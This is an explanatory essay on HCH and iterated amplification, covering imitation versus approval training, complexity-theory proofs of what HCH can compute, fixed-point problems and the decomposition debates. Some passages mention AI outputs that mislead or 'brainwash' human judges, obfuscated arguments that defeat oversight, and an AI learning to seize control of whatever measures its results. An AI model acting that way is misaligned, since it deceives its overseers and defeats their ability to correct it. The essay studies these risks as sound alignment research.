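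Alex Turner rejected the strategy of capturing what we want in a loss function and then getting an AI to care only about minimising it. He argued that each step includes either an unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption, in an essay summarised in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). According to *Four usages of loss in AI*, it makes more sense to start with how we want the AI to think and act, and then explain why a given loss function would produce that kind of thinking.

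Imitation avoids part of this criticism because human values enter through Hugh's answers, so nobody has to write them into the loss. The rest still applies, since Hubinger's argument covers a model that matches HCH perfectly but not why training would produce a model that aims to match it.

### Search inside the tree

William Saunders, another alignment researcher, questioned whether imitation and approval were different methods. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), he considered an amplified overseer that rates possible answers by replying to the question "How good is answer X to Y?". The goal is to find the highest-rated answer in some set. Saunders described an imitation method and a reinforcement learning method for doing this and treated them as members of the same class.

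Wei Dai, a frequent critic of HCH, and Rohin Shah both replied that Saunders's two methods looked like reinforcement learning. Shah said that true imitation would require training the model on the amplified system's own answers to Y. Hubinger agreed and classed both methods as approval-based.

But a tree of people can also select for approval through the way they work. Suppose Hugh, instead of thinking about the clinic, decides to search every possible plan of 100 characters and return the one that sounds best. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts. Hugh splits them into two halves, asks a copy of himself for the best plan in each half, and picks the better of the two. His copies do the same. The search takes 476 levels, which is possible in an ideal tree because its size is unlimited. The winning text is the one that appeals most to the people who read it, and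 it might be a brilliant plan or a string of words that misleads them. A model that perfectly imitates this tree has all the problems of approval-based training, even though it is trained only to imitate.

Hubinger replied that we can instruct the people not to do such things. For example, we could tell them not to "instantiate arbitrary Turing machines", meaning not to carry out, step by step, a program that nobody in the tree understands. Saunders thought these instructions were the very details that needed filling in. In his view, imitation without them is in the same class as approval-based training, and finding restrictions that still leave the system highly capable might take a lot more alignment work. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* similarly reports finding the idea behind imitative amplification less compelling than before, because the line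 between imitation and reinforcement learning is blurrier than it had seemed.

Saunders added that engineers can restrict approval-based methods too. They could automatically reject any answer outside a class that they consider safe. In a debate, they could require every move to be either a sentence from a library that people wrote in advance or a direct quotation from human-written text. A sceptical judge could also reject anything they do not understand, and a model trained on the judge's decisions could reject anything unfamiliar.

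He did agree with Hubinger that imitation is probably safer by default for problems people can solve by dividing them up, without a search for whatever gets the most approval. He would use imitation wherever possible and approval only where necessary, but he worried that approval would often be necessary. For instance, he didn't know how imitation could discover better ways of dividing up problems than the ones people already use.

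### An aligned tree may be a useless one

Wei Dai made a related point about Hubinger's instructions. HCH becomes trivially aligned if the people in it refuse to answer anything except simple arithmetic questions, so calling HCH aligned means little without specifying how capable it has to be. Dai also doubted that people could do without arbitrary Turing machines if each saw only very small messages, since it was unclear how else they would handle complex tasks. Hubinger was also sceptical that a system with such small messages could do much.

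Hubinger called Dai's point about arithmetic a good one and made his own claim more precise. He thought that an HCH built from actual people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to discuss HCH for a particular human rather than for a particular level of ability, because no one knows what strange instructions a given level might require.

With this considerable concession, Hubinger no longer claims that HCH is safe however capable it is, only that a careful designer would be more likely to end up with a weak system than a dangerous one. The designer might then loosen the instructions to get a stronger system, and Hubinger's argument does not establish how far they could go before the tree became dangerous. The argument still helps a designer who would rather have a weak system than take that risk.

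### Hubinger's case that imitation could compete

Hubinger divides competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A safe method that lacks either may make little difference, because other developers will build something else.

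He gave three reasons for optimism about training. The first was that imitative amplification is a language modelling problem, so general progress on language models should carry over to it. Learning from Hugh's answers would then take fewer resources, though someone would still have to collect the answers.

His second reason was that language, including embedded images and video, is probably rich enough to train a system for the most important early tasks. The task he had in mind was helping to design the next, better AI, which takes a lot of thought but no manual skill. If people needed the first advanced system to control a robot hand, imitation probably wouldn't be enough.

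The third reason was a response to a common complaint that imitation treats every example as equally important. Active learning, or giving important examples more weight in the loss, can correct this without changing the optimum.

Hubinger also thought a safe method would be acceptable even if it required somewhat more resources, perhaps by a constant factor. A race with a less careful developer might force a team to use the best option available, but he regarded that as a last resort.

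He was less definite about performance, which depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. If a task needs flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce, Hubinger says, imitative amplification will not be competitive. Approval-based amplification might do better because its models can go beyond what Hugh would think of, but some of their convincing ideas may be worthless. People will notice the problem if bad ideas fail quickly, but if they take years to fail, approval-based training could wrongly appear better than imitation for a long time.

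If pure imitation turned out to be too weak, Hubinger had several fallbacks:

- Infer a reward from the amplified human's behaviour, and use reinforcement learning to train a model on that reward. The optimum is no longer HCH, but the model isn't directly seeking human approval either.
- Train a model to approximate HCH first, and then make it the judge in debates between other models.
- Train a model on imitation and reinforcement learning together, and gradually shift the weight towards imitation. Hubinger expects the limit to be HCH again.
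- Let reinforcement learning improve the model, but don't let its answers move more than a fixed distance from HCH's. The safety of this depends on how engineers measure the distance, and on whether small departures from HCH are harmless.

Except for the gradual shift towards imitation, these fallbacks give up some of the advantage Hubinger claimed for imitation. With HCH as the judge, for example, we would know what the judge is but not how a perfect debater would try to persuade it.

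### Why Christiano and Ought turned towards approval

By the time Hubinger made this argument, Christiano and Ought had moved towards approval-based amplification. Wei Dai summarised their reasons from a September 2019 email discussion with Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders.

One reason was that Saunders, and presumably Christiano, thought approval-based training could also be outer aligned. Dai did not understand their reasons well, and Saunders said he still owed the others a fuller argument.

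Christiano's main worry was about models with limited capacity. The human who consults M can become so capable that no model of M's type could match them. Even the model with the lowest loss then differs from HCH, and it may be a poor imitation unless the loss uses a very sophisticated notion of "close". Hubinger's definition doesn't address this, because he let 𝓜 include every possible function. He agreed that the definition depends on the choice of 𝓜, and said that his choice was "obviously too large".

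Dai suggested that the human could teach at the model's level, much as a teacher simplifies a subject for a child. The human would make the examples harder until the model stopped learning well, then go back and try to improve its performance in another way. Dai said he got no reply.

Saunders also had the practical reason that approval-based amplification was easier to test with people, partly because of the size of the trees needed to complete a task. In Ought's reading experiments, the researchers also had access to human experts who knew the full tree. Saunders still leaned towards imitation wherever it was possible. So the change of direction was partly about which method was easier to study, and it does not show that Christiano or Saunders had rejected Hubinger's view of the optimum.

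### Later positions on HCH

By late 2021, Hubinger no longer defended plain imitative amplification as a complete plan. In the discussion of his 2021 post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* ("prosaic" alignment assumes scaled-up versions of current machine learning), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody would get near-perfect imitations of a human in time, and that imperfect ones would kill us if they did vast amounts of work. Hubinger called this a legitimate response to anyone proposing straightforward imitative amplification, but said it did not answer his own proposal.

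HCH was still central to that proposal. Hubinger wanted a "myopic" model, which chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than by its consequences. He said anything both capable and safe enough to imitate would be something like HCH, which is too inefficient to run directly.

If imitating HCH was not enough, the model could look for the hypothesis h that maximises

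P_HCH(h) × P(data | h),

where P_HCH(h) is how plausible HCH finds the hypothesis before seeing the data, and P(data | h) is how well the hypothesis predicts the data. Suppose HCH gives a probability of 0.6 to the idea that the clinic's queues come from a shortage of receptionists, and 0.1 to the idea that they come from a faulty booking system. If the clinic's records have a probability of 0.02 under the first idea and 0.3 under the second, the products are 0.012 and 0.03. The model would choose the booking system, which HCH alone thought unlikely.

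*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which draws on work with Christiano at OpenAI, develops a similar idea. It aims to get the answers a human would give after learning from all the data the model has seen. The post calls this a research proposal rather than an algorithm because of its open questions. In Hubinger's version, choosing the best hypothesis brings back the kind of search that worried Saunders, because a hypothesis could score well by misleading the people who judge its plausibility. Hubinger thought it would still be safe for a myopic model. A critic compared this to adding more gears to a perpetual motion machine, saying that he was pushing the problem back a step.

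Hubinger later said that improving interpretability tools mattered more than understanding myopia carefully. He also came to think that researchers should explain what kind of model they want and why training would produce it, which is close to Turner's position.

Christiano said in July 2023 that the argument for iterated amplification does depend on the "goodness of HCH". He said this in *Linkpost introducing superalignment*, a discussion of OpenAI's new project to align AI systems much smarter than people. The plan of Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, relied instead on claims about whether teams of weaker AI agents could catch stronger ones in wrongdoing. Leike asked whether a smart agent could get malicious code past a motivated human helped by a similarly smart AI.

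Christiano thought that neither debate nor iterated amplification was likely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he was working on. Much of the obstacle was "obfuscated arguments", which are wrong but so complicated that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find the mistake. Leike said there had never been good reason to expect such methods to scale indefinitely, but he did not expect the problem to interfere with tasks such as alignment research any time soon.

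Both men still expected to divide tasks into smaller ones. Christiano called this a core part of the default approach at all the major AI companies, and his main regret was that he had tried it too early, with GPT-3. He was particularly interested in having people and models judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out, because an AI rewarded for good results may learn to seize control of whatever measures them. But the judges may know less than the AI about the action's consequences. In 2023 he thought judging actions in advance was about as effective as judging results in most areas, but that the gap could grow quickly as AI systems improved.

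## Mathematical results on what HCH can compute and whether it is well defined

Hubinger conceded that careful instructions might leave HCH too weak to compete. Nobody can build HCH to measure its strength, but theorists can replace Hugh with a simple procedure whose limits they know and prove which problems a tree of such procedures would solve. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had already analysed debate this way, using a limited procedure as the judge. Hubinger extended the analysis to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (July 2020).

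### Replacing Hugh with a procedure

Computer scientists judge a procedure by how its running time grows with n, the length of the question. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For a question of 100 symbols, a procedure that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps per second about 40,000 years.

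In Hubinger's idealisation, H is a polynomial-time procedure that can consult M, and M is perfectly trained, so M = Amp(M). A training method "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the designer can choose an H for which every perfectly trained M answers correctly. H can differ from problem to problem, just as Hugh could have different instructions for chess and timetables.

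H can rely on M's answers without being able to check them if H knows that M is perfect, which is a large assumption. Irving and colleagues noted that without this assumption, if the judge accepts only what the judge can verify, debate can solve only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check (a completed sudoku, for example).

Four other classes matter for HCH:

| Class | What a computer needs to solve the problems | Example |
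|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Sorting a list |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, for as long as it takes | Finding who wins a board game that must end within a modest number of moves |
| EXP | Exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n | Finding who wins at chess on larger and larger boards, with no limit on the length of a game |
| R | Any finite amount of time and memory | Any yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly in the end |

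Each class contains the ones above it. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE to be larger than P, but nobody has proved it. EXP is provably larger than P. Some problems are outside R, since no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

### Giving each node one step of a computation

The proofs use Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a small number of states. For each state and symbol, a fixed table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state. Turing machines can calculate anything that ordinary computers can, so a tree that can run any Turing machine within some limit can solve every problem that one can solve within that limit.

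In Hubinger's first proof, each question gives the machine's state, the tape's contents, and the position of the head. Hugh carries out one step, asks M what the machine will eventually output from there, and passes the reply up unchanged. If the machine has stopped, he reports whether it accepted or rejected. The tree is therefore a single chain with one node for each step. In weak HCH the nodes exchange only readable text, which here means text of polynomial length, so the whole tape has to fit into a question of that length, which gives PSPACE.

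On 22 July 2020 Hubinger published a stronger proof, made with help from Sam Eisenstat, in which nobody has to write out the tape. (A commenter on his first post had sketched much the same idea.) Besides the original problem, each question now contains one or two numbers:

- **Step i:** What state is the machine in after i steps, and what symbol is under the head?
- **Step i, cell j:** After i steps, what symbol is j cells to the right of the head? (A negative j means cells to the left.)

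To answer "step i", Hugh asks for the state and symbol at step i−1 and looks up the rule, which gives him the new state and which way the head moves. If the head moved, he also asks which symbol was in the neighbouring cell at step i−1, because that symbol is now under the head.

For "step i, cell j", he again asks for the state and symbol at step i−1, and works out the head's move h (1 for right, −1 for left, 0 for staying put). The cell he wants was j + h cells from the head at step i−1, so he asks for the symbol there, unless j + h = 0. In that case the machine has just written on the cell, and he takes the symbol from the rule. At step 0 he reads everything from the original problem.

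One example is a machine that checks whether a list contains an even number of 1s. It starts in the state "even" over the first digit and moves right one cell at a time. A 1 switches it between "even" and "odd", a 0 leaves its state unchanged, and it stops at the first blank. For the list 1, 1, 0, Hugh and his copies can find the machine's position after two steps as follows.

| Question | What the node finds out about the previous step | Answer |
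|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Nothing; reads the list | even, 1 |
| Step 0, cell 1 | Nothing; reads the list | 1 |
| Step 0, cell 2 | Nothing; reads the list | 0 |
| Step 1 | State and symbol were "even, 1"; the next cell held 1 | odd, 1 |
| Step 1, cell 1 | State and symbol were "even, 1", so the head moved right; cell 2 held 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | State and symbol were "odd, 1"; the next cell held 0 | even, 0 |

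The Hugh at the root does not know in advance when a machine will stop, so he works out a number of steps that is certain to be enough and asks for the machine's state after that many steps. This works because a machine that has stopped stays in its final state.

### Short questions and a very deep tree

Suppose a machine runs for 2⁵⁰ steps, or 1,125,899,906,842,624. The step number and cell number each have at most 16 digits, so apart from the original problem, each question fits on one line. In Hubinger's first proof, the same computation might have required a question containing 10¹⁵ symbols of tape. If the machine ran for twice as long, the step number would need only one more binary digit. The second proof reaches EXP because a machine that runs for exponential time needs step numbers of only polynomial length.

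The tree, however, has 2⁵⁰ levels, because each level goes back only one step. Each node asks up to two questions, so the full tree could have about 2 to the power of 2⁵⁰ nodes, a number with roughly 340 trillion digits. Only about 10³⁰ different questions can arise, so almost all of these nodes repeat work done elsewhere in the tree. A trained model would not need to build the tree, but it would still have to learn the answers. If each round of training takes one second and extends correct answers up by one level, training would take about 36 million years.

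Hubinger proved only lower bounds, so his results don't rule out weak HCH doing more, but a simple count suggests that it could not. If every question has at most polynomial length, there are only exponentially many questions. If, in addition, no question leads back to itself, an ordinary computer could answer them all in exponential time by saving each answer for reuse. If the tree has only polynomially many levels, a computer could explore it one branch at a time in polynomial memory, so the tree could not solve problems outside PSPACE.

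Kennaway complains that a tree gives only the answer Hugh would have reached unaided. This is true of the EXP result, because Hugh could run the same machine alone if he had exponential time and enough paper. But the proof also shows that Hugh can split the job among copies who each see a single line and still get the same answer, at least when he has a program to follow.

### Pointers and strong HCH

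In strong HCH, a question can contain pointers, which are short references to text stored elsewhere. Hubinger stores a Turing machine's tape as a linked list, where each cell's record holds a symbol and pointers to the cells on either side. Hugh receives the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and a pointer to the tape on each side. He carries out one step by changing a few records and passes the new pointers on. The length of the tape no longer matters, so strong HCH can run any Turing machine that is certain to stop, and so decide every problem in R.

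The proof assumes that nobody can tamper with the stored text and that Hugh can use a pointer however much text there is. In an unlimited store, some addresses would be too long for him to read, and no real computer has an unlimited store. R therefore best describes what strong HCH could do if storage size and address length were not constraints.

Hubinger's proofs give imitation no advantage over approval. Approval-based amplification also reaches EXP if H scores M's answer only by how close it is to H's own, because the optimum is then the same as under imitation. Debate reaches PSPACE in its basic form and NEXP if the debaters can cross-examine each other. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time.

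### An optimum that no machine can reach

A commenter on Hubinger's post used these results to argue against relying on perfectly trained models in safety arguments. If physical machines cannot solve problems outside P, and a perfectly trained imitator of HCH would solve them, then nobody can build that imitator. The usual safety arguments are about perfectly trained models, so they would not establish that the models people could train were safe.

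Another reader replied that this assumes PSPACE is larger than P. The EXP result avoids that assumption, since EXP is provably larger than P. Someone else correctly pointed out that computers solve problems outside P when the inputs are small, because the class only describes how the work grows with input size. This does not help much with a computation of 2⁵⁰ levels.

Rohin Shah read the theorems as an analogy, in which P stands for what a person can do alone and the larger class stands for what that person can do with the method's help. The commenter's premise then becomes the claim that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is much less plausible. Shah also thought that P described people badly. He could solve small cases of a problem that is probably outside P, but he could not multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P.

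Shah still thought the proofs were a worthwhile check. He compared them to a proof that a reinforcement learning algorithm finds the best policy if it has unlimited data and computing power. He would trust an algorithm more if its designers had started with such a proof and then adapted the algorithm to practical conditions.

Hubinger agreed with the commenter that arguments about the optimum may not carry over to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the method, but he thought it meant researchers also had to find guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

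On Shah's reading, the theorems are weak evidence that HCH would be capable, but they do not provide the guarantees that Hubinger wanted. For example, a model might learn to run machines correctly for a million steps and guess after that. It would still output "accept" or "reject" for a longer computation, and Hugh at the root could not tell from the output whether the model had computed the result or guessed it.

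Researchers on debate have since tried to model real conditions more closely by limiting the debaters' computation as well as the judge's. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues devised "doubly-efficient" debate, in which the honest debater needs only about T log T steps to defend a computation of T steps. The judge has to supply human judgment only a fixed number of times, however large T is. Hubinger's results for HCH contain no comparable limit on the work that M has to do.

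### Questions with more than one consistent answer

All these proofs rely on questions that get smaller. In Hubinger's proof, the step number falls by one at each level until it reaches zero. If a question can lead back to itself, the equation M = Amp(M) may no longer determine M's answers.

Suppose somebody asks Hugh, "Will the machine answer yes to this question?", and Hugh puts the same question to the machine before he replies. Let p be the probability that the machine says yes, and F(p) the probability that Hugh then says yes. The machine imitates Hugh perfectly if p = F(p). The solutions depend on what Hugh does with the reply:

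| What Hugh does | F(p) | Solutions of p = F(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the machine's reply | p | Every p from 0 to 1 |
| Says the opposite | 1 − p | ½ |
| Asks three times and goes with the majority | 3p² − 2p³ | 0, ½ and 1 |

In the majority case, the result of training can depend on the starting model. If the untrained model says yes 60% of the time, Hugh says yes 64.8% of the time when he consults it. The next model copies this, and Hugh says yes 71.6% of the time when he consults that model. The figure keeps rising towards 100%. If the untrained model says yes 40% of the time, the figure falls towards zero. If Hugh instead says the opposite of what the model says, a model that starts at 60% goes to 40%, then back to 60%, and never settles on the only solution.

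A commenter called cousin_it raised a worse possibility under Christiano's post: HCH might give a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If the machine gives this answer to every question, and Hugh always reads at least one reply before writing his own, then Hugh gives it to every question too. The machine therefore imitates him perfectly, and the equation holds. In cousin_it's other example, HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each Hugh could believe this because the copy below him does, even though no one in the tree has a proof.

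Christiano replied that HCH has a whole class of solutions, even for a fully specified human, unless its questions are well-founded. This means that every chain of questions ends with someone who answers without help. He would not rely on a training method to find the good solution, so designers have to rule out the bad ones themselves.

When questions are well-founded, there are no extra solutions, by the same level-by-level argument that shows perfect training leads to HCH. If Hugh always does the same thing when he gets the same replies, any two perfect imitations of him must agree on the questions he answers alone, and therefore on every question that builds on them. The machine that always answers u already fails on the questions Hugh answers without consulting it.

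A depth limit makes any set of questions well-founded. Let HCH₀ be Hugh with no machine, and let HCHₙ be Hugh consulting HCHₙ₋₁:

HCH₀(q) = H(q, no machine),  HCHₙ(q) = H(q, HCHₙ₋₁).

For any chosen n, this gives exactly one answer to every question, even one that refers to itself. If Hugh repeats the machine's reply, every level gives the answer that HCH₀ gave. But the designer must choose n, and the choice can change the answer. If Hugh always says the opposite of what he hears, the answer alternates between yes and no as n increases, and neither better represents his considered judgment. A low limit also reduces capability, because the EXP proof requires exponentially many levels.

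Christiano's condition rules out answers that support only themselves, but the unique solution can still be bad because a person's mistake can spread. Even if every question is well-founded, somebody near the bottom of the tree may come up with u, by accident or during a search, and u may persuade the people above to pass it on.

### Reflective oracles

The theory of reflective oracles offers another way to handle questions that refer to themselves. Jessica Taylor (2015) explains in *Forum Digest* that Solomonoff induction, a standard mathematical model of prediction, can learn to predict any sequence that a computer program produces. This result doesn't cover sequences produced by a world that contains the predictor, because no program can compute what the predictor does.

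A reflective oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. Given a program and a probability p, it reports whether the program outputs yes with probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle. If the true probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether the program will output yes more than half the time, then do the opposite. The oracle can stay consistent by answering yes half the time, which is the solution p = ½ from the table.

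If answers can be random, at least one solution always exists. For a single yes-or-no question, this follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that if F is a continuous function from probabilities to probabilities, then F(p) = p for some p. According to *Bounded Oracle Induction*, reflective oracles rely on Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. Neither theorem guarantees that the solution is unique or good.

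The alignment researcher Abram Demski used this theory to describe HCH. An ordinary reflective oracle would be far too powerful, since anyone could ask it for the output of any computation, however large. Demski therefore used a bounded version, which limits how long each program runs and how many further calls it can trigger. These limits match the time limit on each person in HCH and the budget for the whole tree. HCH is then a program that simulates a human who can use the oracle only to call simulations of the same human. The bounded oracle can also be described in terms of HCH, because people in HCH could carry out the oracle's programs by hand.

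### A tree that does not learn

Demski mainly wanted to compare HCH with logical induction, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues presented in *Logical Induction* (2016). The algorithm assigns a probability to every logical statement in a formal language and refines those probabilities over time (*Logical Induction Incomplete*). For instance, someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of π might give each possible digit a probability of 10%, then change these probabilities after doing some of the calculation.

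The algorithm works like a market in which imaginary traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders who predict well gain influence. The prices are acceptable if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from them while risking only a bounded amount. In Demski's version, each trader is a way of using the bounded oracle to answer questions, and can also consult the market. Feedback on some of the answers shifts weight towards the better strategies.

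Demski described HCH as a freeze-frame of this process. Even an exponentially large tree is a single moment of thought, because every node contains the same person with the same habits. If Hugh divides questions about the clinic poorly, a thousand copies of him will divide them just as poorly, and none will get better at it over time. Consulting HCH about how to improve on HCH doesn't help, because a person who consults HCH is still HCH.

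A logical inductor also provably gives its later probabilities more weight than its current ones. Given the information that it will later assign a statement a probability of 0.8, it would assign roughly 0.8 now. Nobody has proved that Hugh would, or should, trust HCH in this way.

HCH has the advantage of requiring only a person's answers to questions. Logical induction requires much more information about how a person's beliefs change, and Demski did not know how to apply it to an actual human. He suggested that the two ideas might be combined if people, given enough thought, always noticed and repaired any set of bets that was sure to lose them money. He wasn't sure the comparison would be useful.

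One commenter objected that HCH improves answers by deliberating, whereas logical induction improves them by trial and error, which works eventually but may give influence to strategies with aims of their own along the way. Demski replied that the two are hard to separate sharply, since both involve weighing several hypotheses against the evidence. Still, the objection reveals a real drawback of adding learning to HCH. Hubinger trusted the original tree because it contains only Hugh's way of thinking, but a market also contains strategies that nobody chose.

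*Epistemology of HCH* notes that Demski's comparison can confuse readers who think of HCH as an ideal of human judgment, because the human hardly appears in it. The comparison makes more sense as a study of HCH as a model of computation, like the complexity results.

### Judgment, mistakes and the cost of oversight

Most questions that people would want HCH to answer involve human judgment, which no known program can replace. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains that earlier proofs about checking a single powerful model's claims do not work when the computation can call on an outside source, such as human judgment or the web. Hubinger's strategy is more robust because, when a machine reaches a step that calls for judgment, Hugh can ask M for the symbols that make up the question, read it, and give his opinion, provided the question is short. But the tree then inherits any flaws in Hugh's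 opinions.

The EXP proof also assumes that Hugh makes no mistakes. If one level in a million had an error, a computation with 2⁵⁰ levels would contain about a billion errors. Asking several copies of Hugh and taking the majority answer helps with random slips, but not when every copy misreads a rule in the same way.

The EXP proof also conflicts with the case for safety. The proof covers such a large class of problems because Hugh will run any program step by step, whether or not anyone in the tree understands what it does. Hubinger wanted to forbid this behaviour when he suggested telling people not to run arbitrary Turing machines. An HCH that follows his instruction may still be very capable, but the theorem no longer applies to it. The EXP result and the safety argument therefore do not show that a single HCH is both safe and able to solve every problem in EXP.

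Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate is efficient with your time* that earlier work established which problems debate can solve in principle, but not how much human oversight it would need in practice. They introduce Debate Query Complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. A similar measure for HCH would count the nodes a person has to fill during training before M can be trusted with the rest.

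The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects complexity theory to help determine when an oversight method has a desirable equilibrium, when it is provably impossible, and how large its errors can be. It considers all current debate protocols insufficient in some way. For HCH, the existing proofs cover what an ideal tree could compute when somebody already has a program for the problem. They cannot establish whether real people could fill the nodes when nobody has such a program.

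## Thought experiments on whether a tree of people can solve hard problems

To judge whether HCH could solve problems that nobody has a program for, people have mostly imagined particular trees and asked what would happen in them. The ten-level tree mentioned earlier, with one day and ten questions for each person, comes from a comment by cousin_it under Christiano's original post. It contains

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

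people, who do about three million years of thinking between them. Asked for the hardest problem such a tree could solve, Christiano guessed that it could go from no calculus to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, at least if people could pass each other pointers. He added that this depended on the human, that it was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level. Christiano did not answer.

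It is unclear whether a tree of people can solve hard problems, because each person's share of the work is so small. Nine-tenths of the people are on the bottom level with nobody to ask, so each can do only what Hugh can do in a day with the knowledge he starts with. At the top, Hugh receives the results of three million years of work as ten replies. If he does nothing but read for eight hours at 300 words a minute, he can take in 144,000 words, about the length of a long novel.

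Some of the work would divide easily. Suppose a stone falls 5t² metres in t seconds, and Hugh wants its speed after exactly one second. A copy who knows only algebra can work out its average speed over the next h seconds:

(5(1 + h)² − 5) / h = 10 + 5h.

Another copy can notice that this gets closer to 10 as h shrinks. Together they have found a derivative, the basic quantity of calculus. But somebody had to think of using shorter and shorter intervals, and somebody still has to see that the same method works for things other than stones.

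### Inventing an algorithm in one-day lives

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) made this worry more precise. He imagined copies of a smart person who knows arithmetic but little other mathematics, and who can understand algebra by the end of a day. Each copy lives for at most one day. He asked how these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

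The simplest training methods use the slope of the loss, meaning how the loss changes as each parameter changes. Better methods also use how the slopes change. A table called the Hessian records all of those changes, and it has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Hessian-free optimization avoids writing out the table by comparing slopes at nearby points. Suppose the loss for two parameters x and y is x² + 3xy + 5y². Its slopes are 2x + 3y in the x direction and 3x + 10y in the y direction. At x = 1, y = 1 they are 5 and 13, and at x = 2, y = 1 they are 7 and 16. Subtracting gives 2 and 3, which are the table's entries for how the two slopes change as x changes.

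A copy who knows algebra could do this subtraction if asked, but coming up with the method is harder. Yudkowsky chose the example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any comparison would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Even if such a comparison existed, he thought a person who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to invent it.

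He also ruled out the trick behind Hubinger's proofs, in which people carry out a program step by step without understanding it. If the program is a powerful AI, the people are doing no more than a dog trained to operate a computer, and their good intentions may not affect what the program does. Yudkowsky doubted that people who each live for one day could together achieve great ability in any other way.

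The one-day limit exists because M has to learn from many examples of human work, and collecting enough of them would be impractical if each took a month. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do "nice things". He was much less hopeful about less able people with short lives, and wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each working for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel.

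Christiano had offered AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a model of amplification. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, trains a network to predict the results of the search, and then uses that network to search further ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who has won, which gives the program a standard independent of its own evaluations. He compared HCH to a network that chooses better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. A second network could learn to predict the first one's output after 100 steps. This saves time, but if the first network would never play at a high level however long it ran, the second won't either.

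In replies printed alongside Yudkowsky's text, Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he thought that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. He said they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle the question by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018, so he proposed finding simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would make different predictions. He thought he could demonstrate things he considered harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

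In the comments, Christiano saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up this kind of task without blindly following a program, and he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. In one format, people would leave some of the reasoning as unfinished stubs, and a sceptic would choose which stubs they had to work out in full. When a reader asked two years later whether the demonstrations had appeared, Christiano reported reasonable progress on physics problems, which he considered easier but subject to basically the same difficulties. He said the progress was much slower than he had hoped.

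### How much a person can learn before the day ends

In the same comments, a sceptic argued that HCH could not build up new knowledge unless its people became "human transistors" inside a machine they did not understand. Christiano asked whether this meant that 100,000 scientists, thinking for a week each and one after another, could not match one scientist thinking for a year. The sceptic expected that they could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though the ten million would have about 190 years in total.

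The sceptic's reason was that each scientist needs time to catch up on earlier work. A scientist with a week might spend a day or two learning what earlier scientists had found and still have most of the week left, but one with ten minutes would use them all catching up. The sceptic compared this to *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander about a guild of alchemists whose work takes longer than a lifetime.

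One of the alchemists explains the problem with some arithmetic. Suppose researchers live for 70 years, must learn everything already known before they can add to it, and learn ten times as fast as their predecessors made the discoveries. The first researcher leaves 70 years of research. The second spends 7 years learning it and 63 years adding to it, and leaves 133. In general, if K years of research exist already, the next researcher leaves

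K + (70 − K/10).

This total approaches 700 but never reaches it, because learning 700 years of research would take an entire life.

If each person has Hugh's single day instead of 70 years, the limit is ten days' worth of research. The first 22 people working in sequence would reach about nine days' worth, and the remaining billion could add less than one more. Adding more people would not raise the limit, but giving each person a week would raise it to seventy days' worth. The alchemists' remedy is to have editors rewrite each master's notes more clearly. If this lets students learn twenty times as fast as the discoveries were made, the limit doubles. But the editors have to understand the material first, so they face the same limit as the students.

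All of this assumes that nobody can split up the subject. The alchemist in *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* admits that architects can split up theirs, because one person can work on walls while another works on windows. If a subject has a thousand separate parts, each can reach the limit, and the total is a thousand times larger. Somebody still has to fit the parts together. A reader of the story suggested scholars who each know two branches, although the number needed would grow roughly with the square of the number of branches. A thousand branches make 499,500 pairs, and HCH would have enough people to cover them. It would have more trouble with an idea that requires one person to understand three hundred branches at once.

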